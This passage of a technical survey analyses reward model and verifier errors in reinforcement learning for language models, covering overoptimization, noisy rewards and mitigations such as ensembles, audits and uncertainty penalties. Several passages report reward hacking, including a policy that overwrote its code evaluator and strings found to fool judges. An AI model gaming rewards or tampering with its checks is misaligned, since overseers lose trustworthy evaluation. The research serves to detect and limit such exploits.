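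When C is large, regret can be large even if the average error is small. Suppose nearly all of a policy's responses have a true reward of 1 and a score of 1, but one in 10,000 is worthless and has a score of 2. The average error is only 0.0002, and a test on 1,000 random responses would probably contain no worthless ones. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of a worthless response by e^(1/β). With β = 0.2, 1.5% of responses are worthless. With β = 0.1, 69% are, and with β = 0.04, nearly 100% are. At β = 0.04, the same reward model's average error on the policy's own responses has risen from 0.0002 to almost 2.

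Song and colleagues prove that methods such as DPO need global coverage to be guaranteed to find the best policy, while local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning that samples from the current policy. DPO only compares the responses in its dataset, so it may raise the probability of responses that the reference policy never produces. When training samples from the current policy, the KL penalty applies to such responses directly.

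However, a limit on KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small C. Song and colleagues calculate that the ratio for a response can reach roughly e^(K/π(y)), where K is the allowed divergence and π(y) is the response's new probability. If K is one nat and π(y) is 5%, the ratio can reach about e^20, or almost 500 million. A policy can therefore stay within the limit and still spend 5% of its samples on a response that the reference policy would almost never write.

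### Chance accuracy and unequal spreads

Average error also doesn't measure how errors are distributed among high scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

Suppose a policy answers 60% of the time correctly, and the scores of correct and wrong answers both follow bell curves with a mean of zero. A randomly chosen correct answer then outscores a randomly chosen wrong one exactly half the time, whatever the two spreads are. The probability that best-of-n returns a correct answer is

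n · ∫ 0.6 · f(s) · F(s)^(n−1) ds.

Here f is the density of scores among correct answers, and F(s) is the share of all answers that score below s. The integral adds up the chances that a correct answer has score s and the other n − 1 answers score lower. The table compares a case in which correct and wrong answers have the same standard deviation with one in which the standard deviation of wrong answers is 1.5 times that of correct ones.

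| n | KL divergence, in nats | Accuracy with equal spreads | Accuracy when wrong answers spread wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 60% | 55% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 60% | 37% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 60% | 18% |
| 256 | 4.5 | 60% | 6% |
| 1,024 | 5.9 | 60% | 1.6% |

With equal spreads, the scores of correct and wrong answers have the same distribution, so selection is random. With unequal spreads, selection is still random at n = 2, because choosing between two answers is a pairwise comparison. At larger n, the selected answer comes from far into the upper tail, where most answers are wrong.

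Swapping the labels reverses the result. If the policy is right only 40% of the time and the correct answers have the wider spread, accuracy rises from 40% to 98.4% at n = 1,024. A pairwise accuracy of 50% is therefore compatible with no effect, near-total failure or near-total success.

If correct answers have a higher mean and wrong answers a wider spread, accuracy first rises and then falls. Yano and colleagues estimate that the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at about

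n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)).

Suppose the means differ by 1 and correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about n = 7 if the standard deviation of wrong answers is 1.5, and at about n = 3,000 if it is 1.25. Pairwise accuracy is nearly the same in both cases, at 71% and 73% respectively.

Yano and colleagues tested which pattern real reward models follow, using six that rank near the top of RewardBench 2. They scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and in some settings accuracy fell as n grew. In one breakdown, wrong answers had the higher average score on 11% of problems, where even small values of n can make the selection worse.

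### Errors among the highest scores

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, prove a related result for training with a KL penalty. They rank the starting policy's responses by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and consider scorers that put the same responses in a different order. Reordering the scores doesn't change how far the policy moves. The average true quality after training is

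∫ t(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)),

where u runs from 0 to 1 and t(u) is the true quality of the response with score u. Because the weight e^(u/β) grows exponentially with the score, mistakes near the top count for much more than mistakes near the bottom.

For example, take two scorers that both place the better half of responses above the worse half. The first reverses the order within the worse half and the second reverses it within the better half. Each ranks 75% of pairs correctly. The formula gives these results, where average quality is also the win rate against the starting policy:

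| β | KL divergence, in nats | Quality, worse half reversed | Quality, better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 57% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 95% | 55% |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 98% | 52% |

The last column rises and then falls, like Gao and colleagues' curve, even though the responses and their scores stay the same. Overoptimization can therefore come from a reward model misranking the best responses the policy already writes, as well as from being out of distribution.

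Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote and refined by comparing pairs of answers. The policy won 36.8% of comparisons with a better model of the same size when the pairs came from a strong model, and 33.5% when they came from a weaker one. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons and may have favored policies trained on its own rubrics. But the policy whose rubrics were refined with the strong model's answers also scored higher on a health benchmark with criteria from experts, at 0.316 against 0.291.

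### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

A few extreme errors can defeat a KL penalty altogether. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as true reward plus error and ask how fast the probability of a large error falls. An error X has a heavy tail if

e^(kx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every k > 0,

so that large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential. They prove that with heavy-tailed scores, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the heavy tail comes from error, these policies can have no more true reward than the starting policy.

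The construction takes all responses that score above a threshold t and raises their total probability to 1/t. That adds at least about 1 to the average score. The cost in divergence depends on how rare the responses were before:

| Threshold t | New probability | Cost if P(X > t) = 1/t³ (heavy tail) | Cost if P(X > t) = e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
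| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 1.00 nats |

With the heavy tail, the same reward gain comes to require almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. The light tail still requires about one nat, because the high-reward responses are so improbable under the reference policy that producing them even a small share of the time adds a lot of divergence.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the average true reward without bound if the true reward has no upper limit and is independent of the error, and both are light-tailed.

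They then examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal, which suggests a light tail. Its scores on random token strings were ambiguous. An adversarial search found a string that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Both reward models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

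Light tails don't rule out overoptimization, because the errors may depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but about one response in 800 scores above 6 because of error, while only one in a billion has a true reward that high. As a result, the average true reward is 0.74 among responses that score above 1, but only 0.34 among those that score above 3. It slowly rises again with much stricter selection, but only toward 1. The example has the same structure as the best-of-n contest above, where the worse answers have noisier scores. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw a decline.

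Verifiers that return only 0 or 1, and reward models with a modest maximum score, can't have heavy-tailed errors. For these, a very small KL divergence keeps the average error close to its starting value. But a bounded score doesn't prevent large average errors once the policy has moved a long way, as the collapse under the "python" error showed. For unbounded scores, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average score can be kept finite by limiting Rényi divergence, which weighs large probability ratios more heavily than KL divergence does.

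### Errors that do no harm

The proof by Shang and colleagues that wrong rewards on improbable responses have little effect seems to contradict much of this. Their theorem compares training on the learned reward with training on the true reward, when the two differ by at most Δ and only on some set of responses. Up to training time T, the two policies' probabilities for any set of responses differ by at most ε if the initial probability of the set with errors is no more than

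2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T)).

B is the length of the longest feature vector in the simplified policy, and training time T is roughly the learning rate times the number of updates. If B and Δ are 1 and ε is 1%, the allowed probability is about one in a million at T = 1 and one in 24 billion at T = 2. This is a worst-case bound, so errors on more probable responses may also be harmless, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

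Some errors even speed up training. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all others had −1. When the mediocre response was much more probable at the start, the policy moved to it and stayed there for a long time. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre response a reward of −1, the policy went straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is improbable enough at the start.

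A similar effect appeared in a language model trained to meet two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only responses that met both could then work better, though in some cases half credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

The same mechanism can make a moderate error harmful. If a bad response is common and its score is somewhat too high, the policy may stall on it even though the best response still scores highest.

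These distinctions improve reward model evaluation only a little. Shang and colleagues trained four policies against each of 13 reward models and tried an accuracy measure that ignores misrankings when the worse response scores below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help.

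### When rare errors matter

The results are consistent once we distinguish the policy that optimization would eventually reach from the time it takes to get there. Suppose a bad response starts with a probability of one in a million and scores 1 point above all others. Best-of-n needs about 700,000 samples for an even chance of including it. Under a KL penalty, the best policy produces it more than half the time once β is below 0.072, and almost always at β = 0.04. But if training adjusts each response separately, this response needs hundreds of thousands of units of training time to become common, compared with fewer than ten for a response that starts at 10%.

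The calculation with β describes the end point of optimization, and the theorem of Shang and colleagues covers the early part. A run that samples 1,000 responses per update would produce this response about once in 1,000 updates, so most runs would end long before it mattered. A much longer run, or a best-of-n system with a huge number of samples, could still reach it.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw the true reward fall in reinforcement learning runs of practical length. This is probably because neural networks don't adjust each response separately, and training can reach many errors through gradual increases in score. Suppose response lengths follow a bell curve and the score rises steadily with length. At first, only about 3 in 10 million responses are at least five standard deviations longer than the mean. Once training has raised the mean by three standard deviations, that length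 is only two above the new mean, and 2.3% of responses reach it. A low initial probability offers much less protection against an error when the policy can reach it through a series of more common responses, each scoring slightly higher than the last. The policies in the theorem can also share features between responses, which is why its limit shrinks so quickly with training time.

Whether the policy loses true reward when it reaches a region where the reward model is effectively guessing depends on how the model's errors are distributed. Independent, light-tailed errors reduce the gain without reversing it. Errors that are concentrated among the highest scores, or larger for worse responses, can reverse it within a few nats, even if the reward model's accuracy is well above chance. If the reward model is at chance everywhere and gives good and bad responses the same distribution of scores,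 stronger selection doesn't change average quality.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider optimization far stronger than any in these experiments. An agent that behaves at random achieves little, good or bad, but a highly capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary reward, such as the output of an untrained neural network, can bring about extreme outcomes. In a complex world, most of those are much worse than leaving things as they were. Under the conditions they set out, a reward learned from data also leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Suitably limiting the agent's capability avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

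## How accurate regions affect the guessed ones

A training run usually mixes prompts that the reward model scores accurately with prompts on which it is effectively guessing. Every update changes the same parameters, so what the policy learns from the accurately scored prompts also changes its answers to the others. Noise from the guessed scores affects its answers to the accurately scored prompts in the same way.

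### Two regions and one set of parameters

Suppose every prompt has one correct and one wrong answer, and the policy has a single parameter vector θ. The log-odds of the correct answer are

z_A = a · θ on accurate prompts and z_B = b · θ on guessed prompts,

where a and b are vectors of length 1 that represent the skills each kind of prompt draws on. Their overlap, c = a · b, is 1 if both regions need the same skill and 0 if they have nothing in common. It is negative if what helps in one region hurts in the other.

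An update on an accurate prompt moves θ along a. If this raises z_A by k, it changes z_B by c · k. An update on a guessed prompt with coin-flip scores moves θ along b by a random amount ξ, which changes z_B by ξ and z_A by c · ξ. The same overlap therefore carries signal to the guessed region and noise to the accurate one. But k is positive on average and ξ averages zero, so the signal outgrows the noise over many updates.

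If training raises accuracy on the accurate prompts from 50% to 99%, z_A rises by 4.6. Leaving out the noise, a guessed region that also started at 50% ends up here:

| Overlap c | Final accuracy in the guessed region |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 72% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.2 | 28% |

A policy can improve on prompts whose scores contain no information, and it can also get worse on them even when the scores in the accurate region are all correct.

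The accurate prompts also partly protect the guessed region against drift. If noise lowers z_B by 1, it lowers z_A by c. The accurate prompts then push z_A back up, which raises z_B by c². This recovers a quarter of the loss when the overlap c is 0.5, but only 1% when it is 0.1.

Repeatable errors are more dangerous to the accurate region because their effects on the policy add up. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores on guessed prompts, the policy may start writing longer answers everywhere, unless the scores on accurate prompts discourage it.

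### Score spread and each region's weight

In a plain policy gradient, which subtracts a baseline but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a region's weight depends on how widely its scores vary. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward on any prompt by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

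(average reward variance over all training prompts)^(−1/3).

If the average variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The average covers the whole training set because the parameters are shared, so a prompt whose responses all get the same score may still improve through updates from other prompts. The variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model that gives one policy's responses widely different scores can give another's nearly equal ones. A region's weight may therefore change during training.

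Reward scores sometimes vary little on prompts where the reward model is guessing. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to predict whether a response was the better one of its pair. The variance of the scores was 0.194 for a model with 85% accuracy, 0.116 at 75% and 0.067 at 65%, because the less accurate models gave more scores near 0.5. A plain policy gradient would give such uncertain scores less weight.

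Other guesses vary widely from one reward model to another. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models in the same way and compared the score gaps they gave the same pairs of responses. On a scale from 1 to 20, the variance of the gap between models averaged 2.37 on chat prompts and 0.09 on reasoning prompts. The arbitrary part of the score was therefore much larger on chat prompts, and a plain policy gradient would not give it less weight.

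GRPO removes most of the influence of spread. Consider a batch of 90 accurate and 10 guessed prompts. On the accurate prompts, correct answers score 0.8 higher than wrong ones. On the guessed prompts, long answers score 0.04 higher than short ones, whatever their quality. If the policy gives both kinds of answer equally often, the average push on their log-odds is a quarter of the score gap without the division and one half with it. Averaged over the batch, at a learning rate of 1, this gives:

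| Source of the push | Standard deviation of scores | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 accurate prompts, toward correct answers | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 10 guessed prompts, toward long answers | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

Without the division, the push toward correct answers is 180 times as strong as the push toward length. The division reduces this ratio to 9, which is the ratio between the numbers of prompts in the two groups.

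If the scores on the ten guessed prompts were fresh noise instead, then with groups of eight their combined push would typically be about 0.006 in a random direction. Over 100 updates of constant size, the noise would add up to about 0.06, while the length preference would add up to 5. Standardization is therefore much riskier when the guesses are repeatable.

The balance also shifts as the policy improves. Under an accurate verifier, groups in which every response is correct stop producing updates, whereas coin flips almost never agree on all eight responses. With 10% guessed prompts, their share of the groups that still have reward differences rises:

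| Accuracy on the accurate prompts | Guessed share of groups with reward differences |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 95% | 25% |
| 99% | 59% |

DAPO filters out groups whose responses all get the same reward, as Gupta and Joshi note. If the algorithm refills the batch with other groups, prompts where the reward model is guessing could make up most of it, even though they were only 10% of the prompts the developers chose.

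Some algorithms give even more weight to rare successes. In *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a student project, Budianu and Bejar point out that Maximum Likelihood RL gives each accepted response an advantage of (N − K)/K, where K of N responses are accepted. If a verifier accepts only one of 16 responses, and that one is wrong, the response gets an advantage of 0.94 from subtracting the mean, 3.87 from GRPO and 15 from Maximum Likelihood RL.

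### Inverting the reward for whole questions

Lv and colleagues also tested how much corruption a policy tolerates when the rest of the rewards are correct. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO without a KL penalty. They flipped the rewards of all four responses to a random share of the questions, so correct answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1.

With 40% of questions flipped, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. At 50%, the policy did not learn, as the theory predicts when J is zero. Gupta and Joshi report that training collapsed at 30% flips for another model, Llama-3.1-8B, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value. Lv and colleagues found that this model was weak at reasoning even with clean rewards.

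Flipping a question inverts its rewards rather than making them random. If all questions have equal weight and draw on the same skill, flipping 40% of them leaves 20% of the original push (60% − 40%). Coin-flip rewards on 40% of questions would leave 60%, and they would have to cover 80% of questions to weaken the push as much as the inversion does.

The test was mild in another respect, because the flipped questions were scattered at random among similar ones, so the overlap between the two groups was close to 1. A reward model that fails on all geometry problems, for example, would leave fewer accurate prompts that teach the same skill. The 150 plotted steps, with 128 problems each, covered about a third of the dataset, so the policy probably saw no problem twice and could not memorize which ones were flipped.

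The high score also overstates how much information about correctness survived. When the researchers ignored the answers and rewarded 40 reasoning phrases, such as "we know that", accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, so most of the rise from 5% did not require checking the answer. Accuracy later fell because the policy kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space. Wu and colleagues list this study among those whose gains on Qwen2.5 do not transfer to Llama or OLMo models.

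### Whole groups and single responses

Lv and colleagues write that flipping rewards for single responses would merely slow training and have little effect on the final result. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found more damage from single flips than from flips of whole groups. They trained two policies with GRPO on 374 short programming problems, generating 16 responses per problem. Each problem had three unit tests, and the researchers flipped 10% of the results in four ways:

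| What they flipped together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a group of responses | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single test results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

The figures are final scores, out of a maximum of 1, on 90 validation problems. The policies started at 0.487 and 0.609. Several settings had only one or two runs, so the small differences are uncertain.

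Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If the probability of a flip is p, the average advantages are

E[A′] = (1 − 2p) · A.

Single flips also change which responses get high advantages. Suppose one of 16 responses is correct and passes every test, while the others fail every test. Without noise, the correct response has an advantage of 3.87. Whole-group flips at 10% reduce its average advantage to 3.10. If the verifier instead flips each response separately at the same rate, it wrongly accepts 1.5 of the other 15 on average, and the correct response's average advantage falls to about 2.28. When half the responses are correct, both kinds of noise leave about 80% of the original advantage. Single flips are therefore most harmful on problems the policy rarely solves.

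Real verifier errors seem to lie between these two designs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of rule-based checkers in which failures on eight responses to the same problem had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The problem's difficulty may explain part of that correlation.

With whole-group flips, the Qwen policy's average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the clean run at flip rates up to 20% and was about two points lower at 30%. At 20%, the difference was smaller than its uncertainty, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The best score during training fell from 0.900 without flips to 0.817 at 40% and 0.599 at 50%.

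Even when Plesner and colleagues made the test results random by flipping 50% of them, the policy finished above its starting score. The likely reason is that they never flipped the 0.25 penalty for responses without a code block, so the total reward still favored proper formatting. Part of the score can thus be informative while the rest is a guess.

The researchers redrew the flips each time a problem came up. At a 20% flip rate, each problem had correct rewards four times out of five, so later updates could correct earlier ones. A reward model with a lasting blind spot would not provide those corrections.

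More samples don't necessarily make up for the noise either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports experiments on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on school mathematics problems. The accuracy gap between training with noisy and clean rewards persisted even with many more responses per prompt.

### Wrong labels that stay in place

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, used a setup closer to a fixed region of errors. They chose 2,048 problems, replaced the correct answer to some of them with the policy's own most common wrong answer, and left the other labels correct.

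With up to 30% wrong labels, most policies scored close to those trained on clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science even with 70% wrong labels. But they got worse on graph problems, which are rarer in pretraining data, once 50% of the labels were wrong. Llama models also got worse on mathematics and science at 50%.

On mathematics, the Llama policy's training reward followed nearly the same curve however many labels were wrong, so the policy apparently learned wrong answers almost as easily as correct ones. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to memorization, and an LLM judge found that the policy's reasoning often did not support its correct answers. In the two-region model, a policy that memorizes each answer separately has little overlap between prompts, so correct labels on some prompts can't offset wrong labels on others.

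The researchers further pretrained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning then improved its performance on test problems even when 70% of the labels were wrong. With the same fine-tuning but no extra pretraining, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gain at that noise level.

*Mirage or Method?* reports that a Llama model benefited from spurious rewards on two sets of reasoning tasks, Operation and Counterfactual, so the model family alone does not determine the outcome.

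### Carry-over between domains

Rahman and colleagues also measured how much training in one domain helps in another. They trained policies on eight correctly labeled problems and recorded the gain in percentage points when the training reward leveled off. SCP-Hard contains science problems that the policies rarely solved at first.

| Policy | MATH-500, trained on mathematics | MATH-500, trained on science | SCP-Hard, trained on science | SCP-Hard, trained on mathematics |
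|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.7 | 25.3 | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.1 | 32.3 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10.8 | 7.3 | 1.8 | 3.9 |

Training on eight science problems improved the general Qwen model's mathematics score as much as training on eight mathematics problems did. The policy can't have learned much mathematics from the science problems, so it probably learned something more general, such as finishing an answer in the required format or reasoning step by step. Similarly, training on prompts that the reward model scores accurately might give the policy general habits that help in a guessed region, but not the specialist knowledge it needs there.

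A direct test would randomize the rewards in one domain and keep them correct in the others. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies describes no experiment with this design. The closest result it reports is Egashira and colleagues' finding that false rejections spanning a whole domain led to a plateau. If a verifier rejects every answer in a domain, training on that domain produces no updates, and performance there can improve only through carry-over from the other domains. A plateau would then mean that training on the other domains supplied only part of what was missing.

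Scorers often fail on hard prompts first, so it is useful to know how training on easier tasks affects performance on hard ones. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained policies on the easier tasks of HealthBench, a medical benchmark graded with rubrics, and tested them on the hard ones. An 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.34 on the hard tasks, among the best results, with either of two verifiers whose agreement with reference judges differed (F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.76). With a much weaker verifier (F1 of 0.54), the same policy still did better than before training, but a 1.7-billion-parameter policy fell well below its starting score. These runs show that training on easier tasks can improve performance on harder ones, but because the hard tasks were absent from training, they don't show what happens when those tasks also contribute random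 rewards.

Noise can also damage abilities that the training tasks don't test. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied mathematics training with verifiers that reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that with uncorrected noise, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. This is one result from a small model, and the drop may reflect lost answer formatting rather than lost knowledge. Some of the verifier errors depended on the format of the answer, so they could have pushed the policy in a consistent direction. That would explain such a large drop better than random drift.

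## Detecting guessed regions and limiting the damage

A reward model's score doesn't show whether it is a guess, so developers need other information to limit the damage. They can get it from additional scorers, from the reward model's training data, or by checking some of the policy's answers.

### Disagreement among reward models

If several reward models trained on the same data disagree about a response, at least some of them are wrong. A detector should compare the models' score gaps between paired responses rather than their raw scores, because an offset shared by both responses has no effect on training. Banerjee and colleagues found that the raw scores of their ten reward models varied about as much on reasoning prompts (variance 4.71) as on chat prompts (4.22). But on reasoning prompts, most of this variation was a shared offset, and the models largely agreed on the gaps.

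In 2023, Coste and colleagues proposed two ways to train on such an ensemble (summarized in Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*). Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score any member gives. Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the mean score minus a multiple of the variance between members.

Neither method can remove an error that all members share. If every member overrates a response by 1 point, the lowest score and the mean both rise by 1, and the variance doesn't change. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles outperformed single reward models, but some reward hacking remained because all members had similar error patterns. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining seed generalized better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed. *Evaluator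 Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which disagreement is informative about errors specific to one judge, but optimization can exploit any error that shifts the ensemble's average.

Suppose K members have errors with the same variance v, and any two errors have correlation ρ. Then

- the variance of the average error is v · (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K,
- the expected variance between members is v · (1 − ρ).

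As K grows, the first quantity falls only to ρv, and the size of that remainder can't be determined from the second. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language-model judges are together worth about two independent votes, which in this formula means a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, nine judges would halve a single judge's error variance, and a thousand would still leave 44% of it.

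An ensemble can therefore average out the errors of arbitrary scorers, which differ between reward models, but not those of length scorers, which all prefer the same responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a training run that fits this. Using several evaluators smoothed the reward curve, but late in training the ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics fell, just as with one evaluator.

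Ensembles that use less compute may have members that make more of the same errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs in which all members share one network and differ only in their final linear layer, or in small sets of added weights known as LoRA adapters. It cites a comparison in which the LoRA version worked better against reward hacking, perhaps because its members can differ more.

### Uncertainty from data and from judges

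Another approach is to check whether a response resembles the reward model's training data. Dai and colleagues model the next-token distribution of that data and call a response unsupported if any of its tokens has zero probability under this distribution. They paired the policy's responses with the initial model's and treated a stronger reward model's rankings as correct. The trained reward model ranked 75.91% of pairs correctly when the responses were supported and 58.10% when they were not. Unsupported responses also became more common during training.

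This test detects unfamiliar responses, but not errors on familiar ones. For example, it would not catch a reward model that overrates ordinary bulleted lists. Even among supported responses, about a quarter of the rankings were wrong.

Language-model judges can also report their own uncertainty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that a model trained to predict a target distribution learns calibrated probabilities, but that a general language model used as a judge has not been trained this way on its verdicts. Researchers are testing other signals of uncertainty, such as the network's internal activations and whether the output keeps its meaning when the input changes slightly.

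### Audits of the policy's own answers

The records of a training run can't show whether the verifier accepts wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing two cases with the same verifier, one where every accepted response is correct and one where some are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's labels, so both cases produce the same rewards, gradients and policies, and an alarm based on these records would go off equally often in both.

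The proof covers monitors that have no other information about correctness. A person who can solve the problem, or a program with better tests, has such information, so even a small audit by either can find a common error. If 5% of accepted responses are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong response.

Errors confined to a small region are easier to miss. Suppose one type of prompt supplies 2% of accepted responses, and half of those are wrong. A random sample of 60 accepted responses would include none of these errors 55% of the time. Auditing ten accepted responses of that type would almost certainly find one, so audits should sample each type of prompt separately.

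Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They report that checking 16 samples per task predicted where the leaky coding tests would reward wrong programs. In their account, repairing the 18 worst test suites cut the wrongly rewarded share by about half. In the experiments with planted style biases, an auditing agent that had no information about the judge flagged all six exploited runs. Subtler exploits are harder to detect. On synthetic coding tasks, showing a language model ten attempts together raised its overall detection score from 0.45 to 0.63 out of 1, but its scores for exploits that depend on the meaning of the code stayed between 0 and 0.4.

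### Penalizing or down-weighting uncertain scores

Banerjee and colleagues ask which update is least likely to leave the policy worse than it started. If errors are normally distributed and the update is small, the best update gives more resistance to movement in directions where the reward is uncertain. When errors on different responses are independent, the change in each response's probability is proportional to

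(score − b) / (variance of its error),

where b is a baseline that makes the changes add up to zero.

For example, suppose three responses score 3, 2 and 1, with error variances of 4, 0.25 and 0.25. The baseline is 1.55, and the changes are in the ratio +0.36, +1.82 and −2.18. The response with the highest score gains a fifth as much as the second because its score is much less reliable. In a simulation where the worst of three options had a high but uncertain estimate, the policy ended up worse than it started in 39% of cases when the variance was ignored, and in 0.15% when it was used.

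The simulation supplied the correct variances. In practice, developers may have to estimate them from an ensemble, which understates the uncertainty when the members share an error.

GRPO can also cancel an uncertainty penalty. If all responses to a prompt are equally uncertain, standardization undoes any penalty that lowers their scores by the same amount or factor. Developers who want such a prompt to count for less have to reduce its advantages after standardization or drop the prompt.

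Policy filtration drops individual responses before the update. For instance, developers may discard responses with middling scores if the reward model is more reliable at the extremes. This could do harm if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Dropping samples can also discard weak but useful evidence. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a tool-based verifier to improve majority-vote labels, though only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were correct. Giving approved answers more weight in the vote beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, whereas keeping only the approved answers did harm.

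Down-weighting has also reduced an exploit that a policy had learned. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. The researchers found a pattern in the policy's activations that was associated with shortcuts, and they reduced the advantages of responses that showed it. The exploit rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, but the share of coding problems solved rose only from 1.2% to 12.0%.

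### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a fast reward model for most comparisons and send uncertain pairs to a more expensive language model. Sending uncertain pairs was significantly more accurate on reward model benchmarks than sending random pairs at the same cost, and it improved the policies they trained.

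The benefit depends on sending the judge the pairs on which the reward model is guessing. The reward model from the first section ranks 95% of pairs correctly on nine tenths of prompts and 50% on the rest. If a judge with 90% accuracy ranks the pairs in exactly that last tenth instead, overall accuracy rises from 90.5% to 94.5%. If the judge ranks a random tenth, accuracy stays at about 90.5%. Pairs on which the reward model is confident but wrong never reach the judge, so a consistent preference for longer answers may go uncorrected.

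When a verifier's errors are mostly correct answers that it rejects, developers can skip uncertainty estimates and recheck only the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking with a small verifier raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. This method can't catch wrong answers that the first verifier accepts.

Developers can also train the judge on known exploits. In another study in the survey, researchers fine-tuned a judge on short strings that had fooled it. Over ten training runs, the average number of wrong acceptances fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. But a new search found other strings that fooled the improved judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

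### Removing length from the score

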